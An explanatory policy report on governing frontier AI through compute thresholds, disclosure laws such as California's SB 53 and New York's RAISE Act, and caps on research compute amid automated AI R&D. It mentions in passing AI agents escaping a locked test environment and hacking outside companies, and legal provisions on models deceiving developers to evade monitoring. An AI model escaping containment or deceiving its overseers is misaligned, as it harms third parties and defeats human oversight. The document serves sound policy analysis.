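# National governance of frontier AI through compute controls and research transparency

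## Why governments would act on computing power and research disclosure

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at any given time, which a small number of companies develop. National governance of frontier AI means the laws and other measures a single government uses to try to steer that work. Many of the proposals that American researchers and legislators wrote in 2026 use two levers, both of which follow from how companies build models. One is computing power, or compute, which a government could limit or audit. The other is disclosure, which would require companies to report or publish more of what they know about their own research.

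### How companies build a model and where the compute goes

A frontier model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes how developers design the network and choose its data, train it by adjusting the weights over vast quantities of text and other material, and then improve it with further rounds of training. One such round is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training procedure strengthens the behaviour that scored well. The company then runs many copies of the finished model at once. Running a trained model is called inference, and running it for customers rather than inside the company is called external inference.

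The size of a training run is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, it performs. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) converts that number into money by dividing it by the operations one chip performs in an hour and multiplying by the chip's hourly rental price. The paper assumes a chip that could in theory perform 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second but reaches perhaps 15% to 35% of that rate in ordinary training. At 25% of the theoretical rate and $2.25 an hour, a run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 11 million chip-hours and costs about $25 million.

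That cost covers only the final run. Beforehand, companies run experiments of various sizes, generate synthetic training data and train models that they never release. Denain and Wu, who write for the research group Epoch AI, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development (R&D) in 2024, and that the final runs of its released models took 9.6% of it. Two much smaller Chinese developers disclosed their R&D compute spending when they went public, and the equivalent shares were 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax. These figures cover only three companies and measure spending, not computation. Experiments tend to keep chips less busy, so final runs probably account for a larger share of operations. Still, a rule that applies only to the final run misses most of a developer's R&D compute spending.

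Companies use the rest of their compute to serve customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its compute about evenly between R&D and inference in 2025, and that R&D's share was higher in 2024. Using press reports, Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025, which makes R&D about 60% of the total. Neither estimate separates out internal use, such as running models to write the company's own code or design its experiments.

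Epoch AI compares fleets that contain different chips by counting them in H100-equivalents. According to its *AI Chip Users Documentation*, a chip's value in H100-equivalents is the number of 8-bit operations it can theoretically perform per second, divided by the figure for Nvidia's H100, 1,979 trillion.

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use, December 2025 (median estimate) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
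| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

OpenAI's computing capacity grew about 17-fold in two years, from 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023. But the frontier developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. A control that applies only to them would probably miss most of the world's AI chips.

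### Four properties that make compute governable

Datasets and algorithms are hard to control because anyone who has a copy can make another. Chips are physical goods, and Sastry and colleagues give four reasons they are a practical point of intervention: they can be detected, withheld from users and quantified, and their supply chain is concentrated.

Large-scale training is detectable because it needs thousands of specialized chips in a data center that draws a lot of power. OpenAI's fleet drew about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, enough for roughly 1.5 million average American homes. Computing power is also excludable, meaning that whoever holds the chips can refuse others access to them. This affects OpenAI and Anthropic, which own very little of the hardware they use and rent most of it from cloud providers such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. A few companies dominate chip design,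 fabrication and extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique for printing the finest circuits, so a government could apply a control at a small number of points.

Most of the 2026 designs rely on computing power being quantifiable. A regulator can count chips and operations, but not ideas. Counting is easy mainly for someone with access to the company's records, however. The table's estimate for Google DeepMind runs from 1.0 to 2.5 million because outsiders do not know how Google divides its chips between its AI lab, its cloud customers and its other products.

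Sastry and colleagues argue that with these properties, a government could see more of AI development, shift resources toward the uses it favors and enforce its rules. They list changing the overall pace of AI progress as one possible use of compute controls, although the nineteen authors differ widely on which uses would be desirable. They also acknowledge that better algorithms and chips make any fixed limit less effective over time, that some narrow models are dangerous at small scale, and that companies subject to controls have a reason to hide chips or move them elsewhere. Controls on compute can also threaten privacy, expose trade secrets and concentrate power. The guardrails they propose include exempting small-scale computing and reviewing the controls periodically.

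### What a count of chips leaves out

Knowing how many chips a company has reveals how much computing it could do, but little about how it uses them. The same cluster can answer customers' questions, run experiments or train a successor model. Even training and inference can be hard to tell apart, because reinforcement learning consists largely of running the model and grading its output.

As methods improve, the same number of FLOP can also train a more capable model. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, says training efficiency may be improving tenfold or more each year. At a tenfold rate, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train this year would take 10^25 next year, and a threshold between the two would no longer cover it.

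The argument for adding disclosure to compute controls is that outsiders lack information they need about AI companies' research. IFP's 2026 report on automated AI research lists what they would need to learn, including how companies divide compute between training, experiments and inference, how far internal models are ahead of public ones, which research tasks staff delegate to AI, and how often a human reviews the work. American law requires companies to disclose very little of this. Companies used to publish more of their methods by choice. OpenAI described GPT-3's architecture, training and data in detail in 2020, and in 2022 Google published scaling laws, the measured relationship between compute, data and a model's performance. By contrast, outsiders poorly understand how capabilities grow with reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can check, even though that method has driven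 much of the recent progress.

### Automated AI research and the July 2026 letter

Much of the recent urgency about both policies comes from automated AI R&D, in which AI models do most or all of the research on AI. If a model helps its developers build a better one sooner, and that model helps even more, progress could accelerate. This research requires software engineering to write the code for experiments and training runs, and judgment about which experiments are worth trying, which IFP and others call research taste. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October 2025 that the company aims to have a "true automated researcher" by March 2028. In January 2026, Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, predicted that the current generation of AI might be only one to two years from building the next one autonomously.

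Events in the summer of 2026 made the subject more concrete. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), on June 4 Anthropic became the first frontier company to call explicitly for a globally coordinated pause mechanism, and disclosed that Claude now wrote more than 80% of its internal code. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the open internet and hacked into at least two outside companies.

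A week later, on July 28, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). An early version had 1,171 signatures. The number passed 1,200 within a day (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*) and was 1,324 on August 2, according to the programmer Simon Willison (2026). Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Thinking Machines.

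The signatories asked the US government to back international work on technical and governance tools that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier" as AI development becomes automated. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. They reasoned that society may need the option to buy time, but that competitive pressure keeps any company or country from slowing down alone, and no way yet exists to slow everyone down together. OpenAI as a company endorsed much the same view in a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

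The letter's wording left room for people who want quite different things. John Schulman of Thinking Machines hoped that companies would voluntarily start designing coordination mechanisms before any government involvement, while Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "we must coordinate to slow down the race". IFP calls the term "pacing" vague. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit forecasting group, defines it more exactly in *How to pace the US frontier*, a response to the letter from August 2026. There, pacing means moderating when developers in a given jurisdiction produce AI above a specified level of capability.

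### Testing the letter's claims

IFP found three claims in the letter, none of which the signatories had argued in detail: that companies are close to fully automating AI R&D, that doing so would pose serious risks, and that building the option to pace AI development is a good response.

There is evidence for the first. IFP cites work by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, showing that the length of software tasks models can complete has doubled about every seven months. Length is measured by how long the tasks take people. The trend is least certain for the longest tasks, because METR (2026) timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. On an open problem in AI safety, Anthropic's models achieved a 97% improvement in five to seven days, compared with 23% for two human researchers given a similar amount of time. In a simple METR forecast, AI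 automates over 99% of AI R&D tasks by 2032.

However, AI that is better at research tasks does not necessarily speed up AI progress. Thomas Kwa of METR points out that if the work other than coding is a strict bottleneck, it limits how much faster coding can help. If half of a research team's time went to other work, and every result still needed its usual share of that work, even instant coding could at most double the output. A company where AI writes 80% of the code is therefore not necessarily doing research five times as fast. IFP adds that, because of compute shortages and diminishing returns, full automation might only sustain the existing trend. When IFP wrote, the measurements conflicted. Anthropic's benchmarks put its recent Mythos models on a new, steeper trend, while Epoch AI's independent benchmarks showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. According to Epoch AI, an earlier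 acceleration in 2024 seemed to coincide with the release of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. A faster pace therefore does not by itself show that AI is doing the research.

Stronger evidence came in November with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff had spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic, using about fifteen interviews and internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measure is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that growth on this index since October 2025 has been 1.9 times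 as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including the models of all developers gives 1.4.

Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. METR is also confident that faster growth in training compute is not the explanation, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at about this point, a doubling of the pace of progress that is plausibly due to AI. The company wrote in a stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks it already has (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*).

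These findings favor the letter's first claim, but they come from one company and mostly involve tasks with clear answers, so it is unclear how much faster messier work has become. People were also still directing the research, and doubling its pace under their direction falls well short of full automation. The evidence's greatest weakness is that outsiders cannot check it. Anthropic redacted a majority of what METR had found most informative, to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR saw that material only because Anthropic allowed it to, and a government that relied on such arrangements would also depend on the company's consent.

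For the second claim, IFP found plausible arguments but little measurable evidence. New capabilities for cyber or biological attack could arrive faster than defenses against them. Models could improve faster than a company's ability to monitor them, and the July escape at OpenAI is an early warning of this. A company whose internal models are far ahead of everyone else's could also gain outsized economic or political power. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

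On the third claim, IFP says the answer depends on how a government paces AI development. Slowing AI down delays medicines and reduces growth. But if serious harm comes before anyone has prepared, IFP expects public pressure to produce hasty measures, such as broad bans on new data centers, that would slow AI research and also block useful applications. It therefore supports preparing now and making any later slowdown depend on risk thresholds.

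### The main designs

Disclosure duties require companies to report on their models and how they handle risk, often once training compute passes a set number of FLOP. A research cap limits the share of its compute that a company may use for AI R&D, leaving the rest for customers or safety work. Under a waiting period, a company may not use a new model for its own AI research until some months after training ends. The AI Futures Project suggests nine months. Open research, in its full form, lets everyone see whatever an AI researcher can see about how to build models, while the weights and customers' data stay protected.

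Bans forbid AI development beyond a fixed point. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, proposes a ban through an international agreement, under which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict large training runs and dangerous research. Rising limits let AI advance in supervised steps. *AI 2040*, published by AI Futures Project in July 2026, takes this approach in its central proposal, Plan A. Under Plan A, an international deal would make all AI research public and delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until 2040.

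## Compute thresholds and disclosure duties

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute, stated in FLOP, above which a developer has legal duties. It does not limit how much compute a developer may use. Under the American state laws, a developer that crosses the threshold must publish documents about its model and report certain risks and incidents to the government.

### Estimating a model's training compute

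A common rule of thumb estimates a language model's training compute, in operations, as 6 × parameters × training tokens. Parameters are roughly the model's weights, and tokens are short pieces of text, often parts of words. For each token, each parameter is used in about one multiplication and one addition when the model makes a prediction, and in about four more operations to calculate how to adjust the weights.

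A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

This is 3.6 times the European Union's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but about a third of the 10^26 FLOP that California and New York chose. At the chip price and efficiency assumed earlier, the run would cost about $90 million, and a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $250 million. To reach 10^26 FLOP with the same number of parameters, the developer would need to train on almost 42 trillion tokens.

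The rule covers only the main training run, called pre-training. Reinforcement learning can add a lot more compute. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) cites a report that xAI used roughly as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training when it developed Grok 4. If the developer of the 400-billion-parameter model did the same, the total would be 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP, still below the American threshold. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for these the rule should count only the parameters used.

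Regulating models by what they can do would be more direct than regulating them by training compute, but a developer knows roughly how much compute it plans to use before training starts. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) explains that developers and governments often learn of a model's capabilities only after training, or even after release, when someone may already have stolen or misused it. A high compute threshold also spares small companies, which cannot afford training runs of that size.

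### California's SB 53

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count toward the total. A developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year is a "large frontier developer" and has further duties.

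Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model or a substantially modified one. A smaller developer's report contains mostly basic product information, such as the release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators were involved. It must also publish and follow a safety framework that explains, among other things, how it decides that a model has become dangerous, what it does in response, and how it protects unreleased weights.

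The law calls a harm catastrophic only if a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control.

Some information goes only to the state. Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days. If an incident puts lives at imminent risk, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The public cannot obtain these reports through a records request.

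The office must review incident reports, but the law does not assign anyone to decide whether a company's safety framework is good enough. An analysis for the California State Assembly noted that the bill sets no particular standards for the disclosures and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. Enforcement relies on civil penalties and a ban on materially false statements. A company with a weak framework can therefore comply if it publishes the framework and follows it. It can also weaken the framework later if it publishes the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days.

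The definition of "deploy" covers only making a model available to someone else, so a company could use a new model for its own automated AI research for months without publishing a transparency report. During that time, the quarterly summary may be the state's only source of information about the model.

The definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. Theft of model weights and loss of control of a model count only if they lead to death or injury. The most plausible ground for a mandatory report of the July 2026 escape at OpenAI would have been a clause about deception. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Lawyers could argue either way about whether the escape met those conditions.

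### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version of New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 and the final version in March 2026, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It has the same compute and revenue thresholds as SB 53. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that the two laws also require identical frameworks and transparency reports.

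New York's deadline for reporting incidents is shorter, at 72 hours after a company has good reason to believe one has occurred. The state also creates a dedicated regulatory office within its Department of Financial Services. Under the text published by the New York State Senate, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement with this office. The statement names the developer's contacts and, if the company is privately held, everyone who owns 5% or more. Large developers pay the office's costs. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

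The office can also add reporting requirements by rule, without a new law. But it starts with little capacity, and got its first full-time employee only in September 2026 (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). Registration opened on November 10 (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026), and a week later the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). The final version of the law dropped the outside audits and whistleblower protections in earlier drafts (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*). A third state law, Illinois's SB 315, also takes effect in 2027.

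### The European Union and China

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The EU's AI Office can also designate a model below that threshold because of its capabilities. Since August 2025, developers of these models have had to assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The model in the worked example would fall under these rules in Europe but under none of SB 53's in California. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that European developers disclose information directly to regulators, while California requires developers to publish transparency reports on their websites.

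China's filing rules have no compute threshold and depend on a service's audience. Under interim measures in force since August 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The measures do not apply to models that a company develops but does not offer to the public, so they reveal little about internal research.

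### Federal proposals in the United States

President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, but President Trump rescinded it. Trump issued his own order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, in June 2026. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology, describes the order's focus as voluntary preclearance, a government check before release that companies can decline. At about the same time, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft that imposes no duties unless Congress passes some version of it.

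The government may already be doing more than the order suggests. According to *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a paper by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), by August the administration was regularly preventing the release of frontier models on criteria it had not specified. ARI wants Congress to replace such interventions with fixed rules. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published on June 2, 2026, calls for a quite different federal law. Both proposals give a role to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body.

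| | OpenAI, June 2026 | ARI, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of the most capable models, with no number given | Developers that have trained or begun a model of at least 10^26 FLOP and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year |
| What the public sees | Safety frameworks, transparency reports and the findings of government tests | Safety frameworks, test results for released models and regular risk reports |
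| What the government receives | Measurements of how far AI is speeding up AI research | Confidential quarterly filings on automated AI R&D, and incident reports |
| Who checks | Private auditors once a year, certified assessors periodically, and CAISI before a release | Government examiners, perhaps joined later by accredited private firms |
| State laws | Congress overrides those covering the same risks | States may set stricter rules |

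Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models before public release, but it could only recommend changes. The company would make the final decision and could release the model if CAISI missed a deadline set by law. Khan points out that the requirement would therefore be only as strong as CAISI's staffing. Eight days later, Anthropic proposed a testing regime in which the government could block or reverse the deployment of models that fail.

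Khan's main objection is about timing. Congress could override state laws with a single vote, but the plan's most important duties rely on methods and institutions that do not exist yet. There is no agreed way to measure AI's progress at improving itself, no accepted test for loss of control, and no established group of certified assessors. If Congress overrode state laws first, SB 53 would stop applying years before its replacement worked. OpenAI writes that states should lose their powers once the federal framework is "in place", but this could mean either when Congress has passed it or when CAISI can carry it out. A bill could solve the problem by keeping state laws in force until CAISI meets stated conditions.

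Another of Khan's criticisms, which applies equally to the state laws, is that companies write their own transparency reports and decide which trade secrets and security details to remove. OpenAI's annual audit would test whether a company follows its framework, but not whether its public report is complete. Khan suggests that companies file an unredacted copy with a regulator, which could then judge disputed deletions. SB 53 requires developers to keep the unredacted text for five years, but not to send it to anyone. Khan also questions the need for a new industry of private assessors, since a government team might be faster and more independent while there are only about five frontier companies.

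ARI chose government examiners, who would check both that each company's safety framework meets minimum standards set by a federal regulator and that the company follows it. ARI based this approach on the Federal Reserve's continuous supervision of the largest banks. It concedes that the government probably could not keep up as the number of companies and models grows, so it would let accredited private firms take over some of the work, but only the government could judge whether a framework was adequate.

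In the quarterly filings, companies would tell the government what share of compute in each category of research went to autonomous work by AI, and what share of the AI output people checked. METR obtained this kind of information from Anthropic only with the company's permission. Companies would have four business days to report a major change. Most of the filings would stay confidential. The public would see only summaries on safety, evaluation and oversight, and periodic reports that combine the companies' data.

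CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, argues for more openness than this. It thinks companies should publish enough test evidence for outside experts to judge whether the companies are following their frameworks, and should disclose who has access to their most powerful capabilities. CSET accepts that some information about capabilities and incidents should go to a government body first, but it warns that too much secrecy would prevent civil society from responding and could cause mistrust abroad.

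### Belfield's phased regime

The state laws mostly apply once a model is trained and ready for release. Belfield, then a researcher at the University of Cambridge, proposed a domestic regime that would start earlier and become stricter as models grow more capable. Each of its four phases begins with a duty to inform the government, which could later gain the power to inspect or refuse.

1. Companies notify the government before a frontier training run. Later they would have to submit a risk assessment, perhaps in the form of a safety case, and eventually they might need approval to start.
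2. Companies report how they protect the training process and the weights. The government could then set minimum levels of security. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no company had reached the third of five levels defined by the research organization RAND, which would probably stop organized cybercriminals.
3. Companies report large data centers, frontier training runs and big computing jobs by foreign customers. Auditors would later receive anonymized reports of chip use, and inspectors might visit.
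4. Companies share the results of their safety tests. Independent bodies would later run the tests themselves, and a regulator could decide whether to authorize release.

A company that refused to take part would lose access to large numbers of advanced chips. This gives the plan more force than a fine, since no developer can train a frontier model without those chips. But Belfield built the plan on reporting duties from Biden's order, which is no longer in force. SB 53 covers parts of the second and fourth phases through its frameworks and transparency reports. It does not require developers to announce training runs in advance, and it has no equivalent of the data center reports.

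Belfield's plan explicitly assumes that the most dangerous models will continue to need enormous, expensive and visible training runs that only five to ten companies can afford. The case for it would be much weaker, Belfield writes, if better algorithms or training runs split across many sites changed this.

### Does a threshold find the right models?

A fixed threshold covers more models every year. Epoch AI estimates that in February 2025 xAI's Grok-3 became the first model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected how many would follow. It used investment, chip performance and training time to estimate the size of each year's largest training run, then assumed that the training compute of other models would be distributed below that level much as in the past.

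| Scenario | Models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative: investment levels off | about 10 | 61 |
| Median: recent trends continue | about 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive: investment booms and spreads | about 80 | 528 |

These figures include only notable, publicly known models and do not count later versions of a model separately. A regulator could receive many more reports, because SB 53 requires a new one for each substantial modification. But one company can train several models, so the number of regulated companies would grow more slowly than the number of models.

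In the median scenario, the largest training run grows 4.6-fold a year. A threshold that only the largest run could reach in early 2025 would have to rise about 21-fold by early 2027 to still capture only the largest run. Epoch AI concludes that regulators will have to either cope with many models or raise the threshold.

Raising the threshold creates a different problem, because the compute needed for any given capability keeps falling, perhaps tenfold a year by the IFP estimate mentioned earlier. A threshold that rises to keep up with the largest companies exempts more of the models that have caught up with last year's frontier. The regulator could avoid this by leaving the threshold alone, but would then have to deal with hundreds of models, many of them unremarkable by that point.

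California's SB 53 acknowledges that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the law's definitions, but only the legislature can change them. ARI proposes that the regulator adjust the threshold on a fixed schedule and eventually replace it with a definition based on capabilities.

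The second test in each law or proposal affects which developers avoid its full duties. Under SB 53's revenue test, a well-funded company with little revenue has only the basic duties, even if its model is the largest in the world. ARI's spending test would cover that company. At current prices, almost anyone who uses 10^26 FLOP to train a model within a year will also spend $100 million. But if cheaper chips brought the cost of such a run below $100 million, ARI's spending test would start to exempt developers who had met the compute threshold.

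Ord examines a further weakness, the growing use of inference compute. A reasoning model gives better answers with more computation per question. Ord cites work suggesting that ten times more inference compute can improve performance as much as three to ten times more pre-training compute. By that measure, the model in the worked example, trained with 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, could match one trained with more than 10^26 if its operator gave it ten times the usual inference compute. Ord gives a more extreme example, in which a model trained with 10^24 FLOP might perform like one trained with 10^27 if it used 10,000 times more inference compute. SB 53 does not count the compute that customers use after release.

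The gains often level off, and some tasks benefit much less than others. Few users could afford 10,000 times the normal cost for everything they do, but somebody planning a cyberattack or a biological weapon might need high performance on only a handful of tasks.

Companies can also use inference during training. They can let a model think for a long time about difficult problems, train a new model to give the same answers quickly, and repeat. Ord warns that the best internal models could improve a great deal this way without anyone outside the company knowing. The EU counts this compute toward its threshold, but according to Ord the rules apply only when the company puts the model on the European market. A threshold based on one model's training also leaves out the experiments that lead up to it.

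Defenders reply that thresholds are only a first filter. Belfield treats crossing the threshold as a reason to assess a model, and the assessment then determines how dangerous it is. Ord thinks abandoning thresholds would be a mistake, because the most capable models will probably still be those with the most training compute, and these models also benefit from extra inference compute. He suggests testing models with generous amounts of inference compute, or adding a lower threshold for models designed to use a lot of it, although a second threshold would make the rules more complicated.

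This reply is convincing where someone carries out the assessment, as ARI's examiners and the regulators in Belfield's later phases would. Under SB 53 and the RAISE Act, crossing the threshold leads mainly to documents written by the model's own developer, so no second stage corrects the threshold's errors. Even good examiners can only clear a harmless model that the threshold caught; they will never see a dangerous one that fell below it. A safer approach would therefore set the threshold fairly low, ask little of the companies that cross it beyond notifying the government, and keep the expensive duties for models with worrying test results.

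## Caps on computing power used for AI research

An R&D compute cap directly limits how many chips a developer can put into building its next model, which a compute threshold does not. The AI Futures Project published two designs in 2026. The August design sets minimum shares of compute for customers and safety research and leaves the rest for capabilities R&D, while the November design caps capabilities R&D directly. California's December bill, SB 27, also contains a cap. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues think it could meaningfully slow AI development (*Analyzing SB 27*, 2026).

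### The August design: minimums for customers and safety

Under the August design, each frontier company must use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that it publishes. That leaves at most 5% for capabilities R&D, including experiments, training and the AI agents that do research. The AI Futures Project offers these percentages as examples, but it is confident that strict limits make sense from roughly the point when AI fully automates software engineering, which it calls Automated Coder. Its members' median forecasts for that point range from 2027 to 2030.

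The customer minimum lets companies keep earning revenue, but it fails if they use the work done for customers as training data. A company could have an outside firm generate data with its models and then buy that data, or it could train on customers' conversations. The project would therefore have companies agree to do neither.

A different problem with the safety minimum is that a lot of safety research also makes models more capable. A regulator would struggle to separate the two, because the company knows far more about its own experiments. The project therefore proposes that companies publish the research they do on these chips, so a company that used them for capabilities research would pay the full cost and share the benefit with its competitors. The minimum would start at about 5%, low enough to be tolerable even if companies effectively used all of it for capabilities. It would rise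 to 25% only once the arrangement was producing safety results without much capabilities progress. The project proposes that companies and the government pilot a minimum of 5% to 20% immediately.

Even then, the project expects some spillover. When it modeled the design, it assumed that the 25% of compute for safety would advance capabilities as much as another 5% for capabilities R&D. The company in the example would in effect have 100,000 H100-equivalents devoted to capabilities, twice the nominal figure. Nobody has measured the spillover. If it were twice as large as assumed, the effective figure would be 150,000.

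### The November design: a direct cap

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) addresses spillover by counting compute as capabilities compute if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even if the same work also makes models safer. The definition covers experiments to improve algorithms and data, data generation, training, and any internal use of models that supports these activities. It also covers customer use that the company later trains on.

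The example company starts with 66% of its compute on capabilities: 64% for R&D and 2% for customer use that feeds into training. The example then reduces this share to 20%. If the company had one million H100-equivalents, it would reallocate them as follows.

| Use | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities R&D | 640,000 | 190,000 |
| Customer use that feeds into training | 20,000 | 10,000 |
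| Other customer use | 190,000 | 510,000 |
| Automatic checks for misuse | 40,000 | 110,000 |
| R&D with little effect on capabilities | 40,000 | 110,000 |
| Idle | 70,000 | 70,000 |

The change frees 460,000 H100-equivalents. Customers get 320,000 of these, which gives them about two and a half times as much computing as before. Misuse checks grow roughly in line with customer use, and research that does little for capabilities, mainly safety research, gets almost three times its previous compute. A 15% cap would leave 150,000 for capabilities research and free another 50,000 for the other uses.

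Auditors would have to check that companies sort their work correctly. Under the broad definition, safety research that also improves models counts toward the same 15% as ordinary capabilities research, so a company under commercial pressure might drop it. The August design protects this research better, as long as the company is willing to publish the results.

Because the cap is a percentage, it also loosens in absolute terms as the company buys chips. Anthropic's spending on compute doubled about every six months from mid-2025 to mid-2026, as the economist Gan notes in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026). If the example company's fleet grew that fast, the company would again be using 660,000 H100-equivalents on capabilities about 13 months after a 15% cap took effect. Without the cap, it would be using 2.9 million by then. In *How should you slow down AI progress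 if it becomes necessary?*, the blogger felipecalerof instead proposes a fixed annual limit on each company's total R&D compute, with a tax that rises as the company approaches the limit. A fixed limit does not loosen when the fleet grows, but regulators would need to stop companies from splitting up to get several allowances.

### Why progress slows by less than research compute falls

Going from 66% to 15% cuts the compute for capabilities by a factor of 4.4. Progress would slow by less than that, partly because a company with fewer chips drops its least promising experiments first. It also keeps its researchers, its existing models and what it has already learned.

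Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple formula for this relationship, which comes from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

If research labor stays the same, cutting the share of computing power used for AI research from 66% to 20% reduces software progress to about 58% of its previous rate, and cutting it to 15% reduces progress to about 51%. But AI agents supply more and more of that labor, and they run on the same capped computing power. As they do more of the research, the percentage drop in software progress gets closer to the percentage drop in research computing power.

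Tadepalli also argues that recent evidence supports this type of rule. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration at Anthropic to AI. But when AI helps researchers produce more ideas, the company also has a reason to buy more compute to test them. Once Tadepalli accounts for that extra compute, AI's share falls below half. If R&D compute explains so much of the speed-up, restricting it should have a large effect.

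Gan also accounts for growth in the number of chips. The model covers the period between Automated Coder and AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything. At full speed this takes 18 months, a figure Gan takes from the AI Futures Project. Research speed depends on the square root of the compute used for it, so halving the research share reduces speed to 1/√2, or 71%. Total compute doubles every six months, which means that research capacity doubles every twelve. The period then ends after *t* months, where

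2^(t/12) = 1 + 1.83/m.

Here *m* is the speed after the cut as a fraction of full speed with the same total compute, and 1.83 is 2^(18/12) − 1. With *m* = 0.71, the period lasts 22.1 months, a delay of 4.1 months. Without growth in compute, the delay would be 7.5 months. For a cut from 66% to 15%, *m* is 0.48 and the same formula gives a delay of about nine months.

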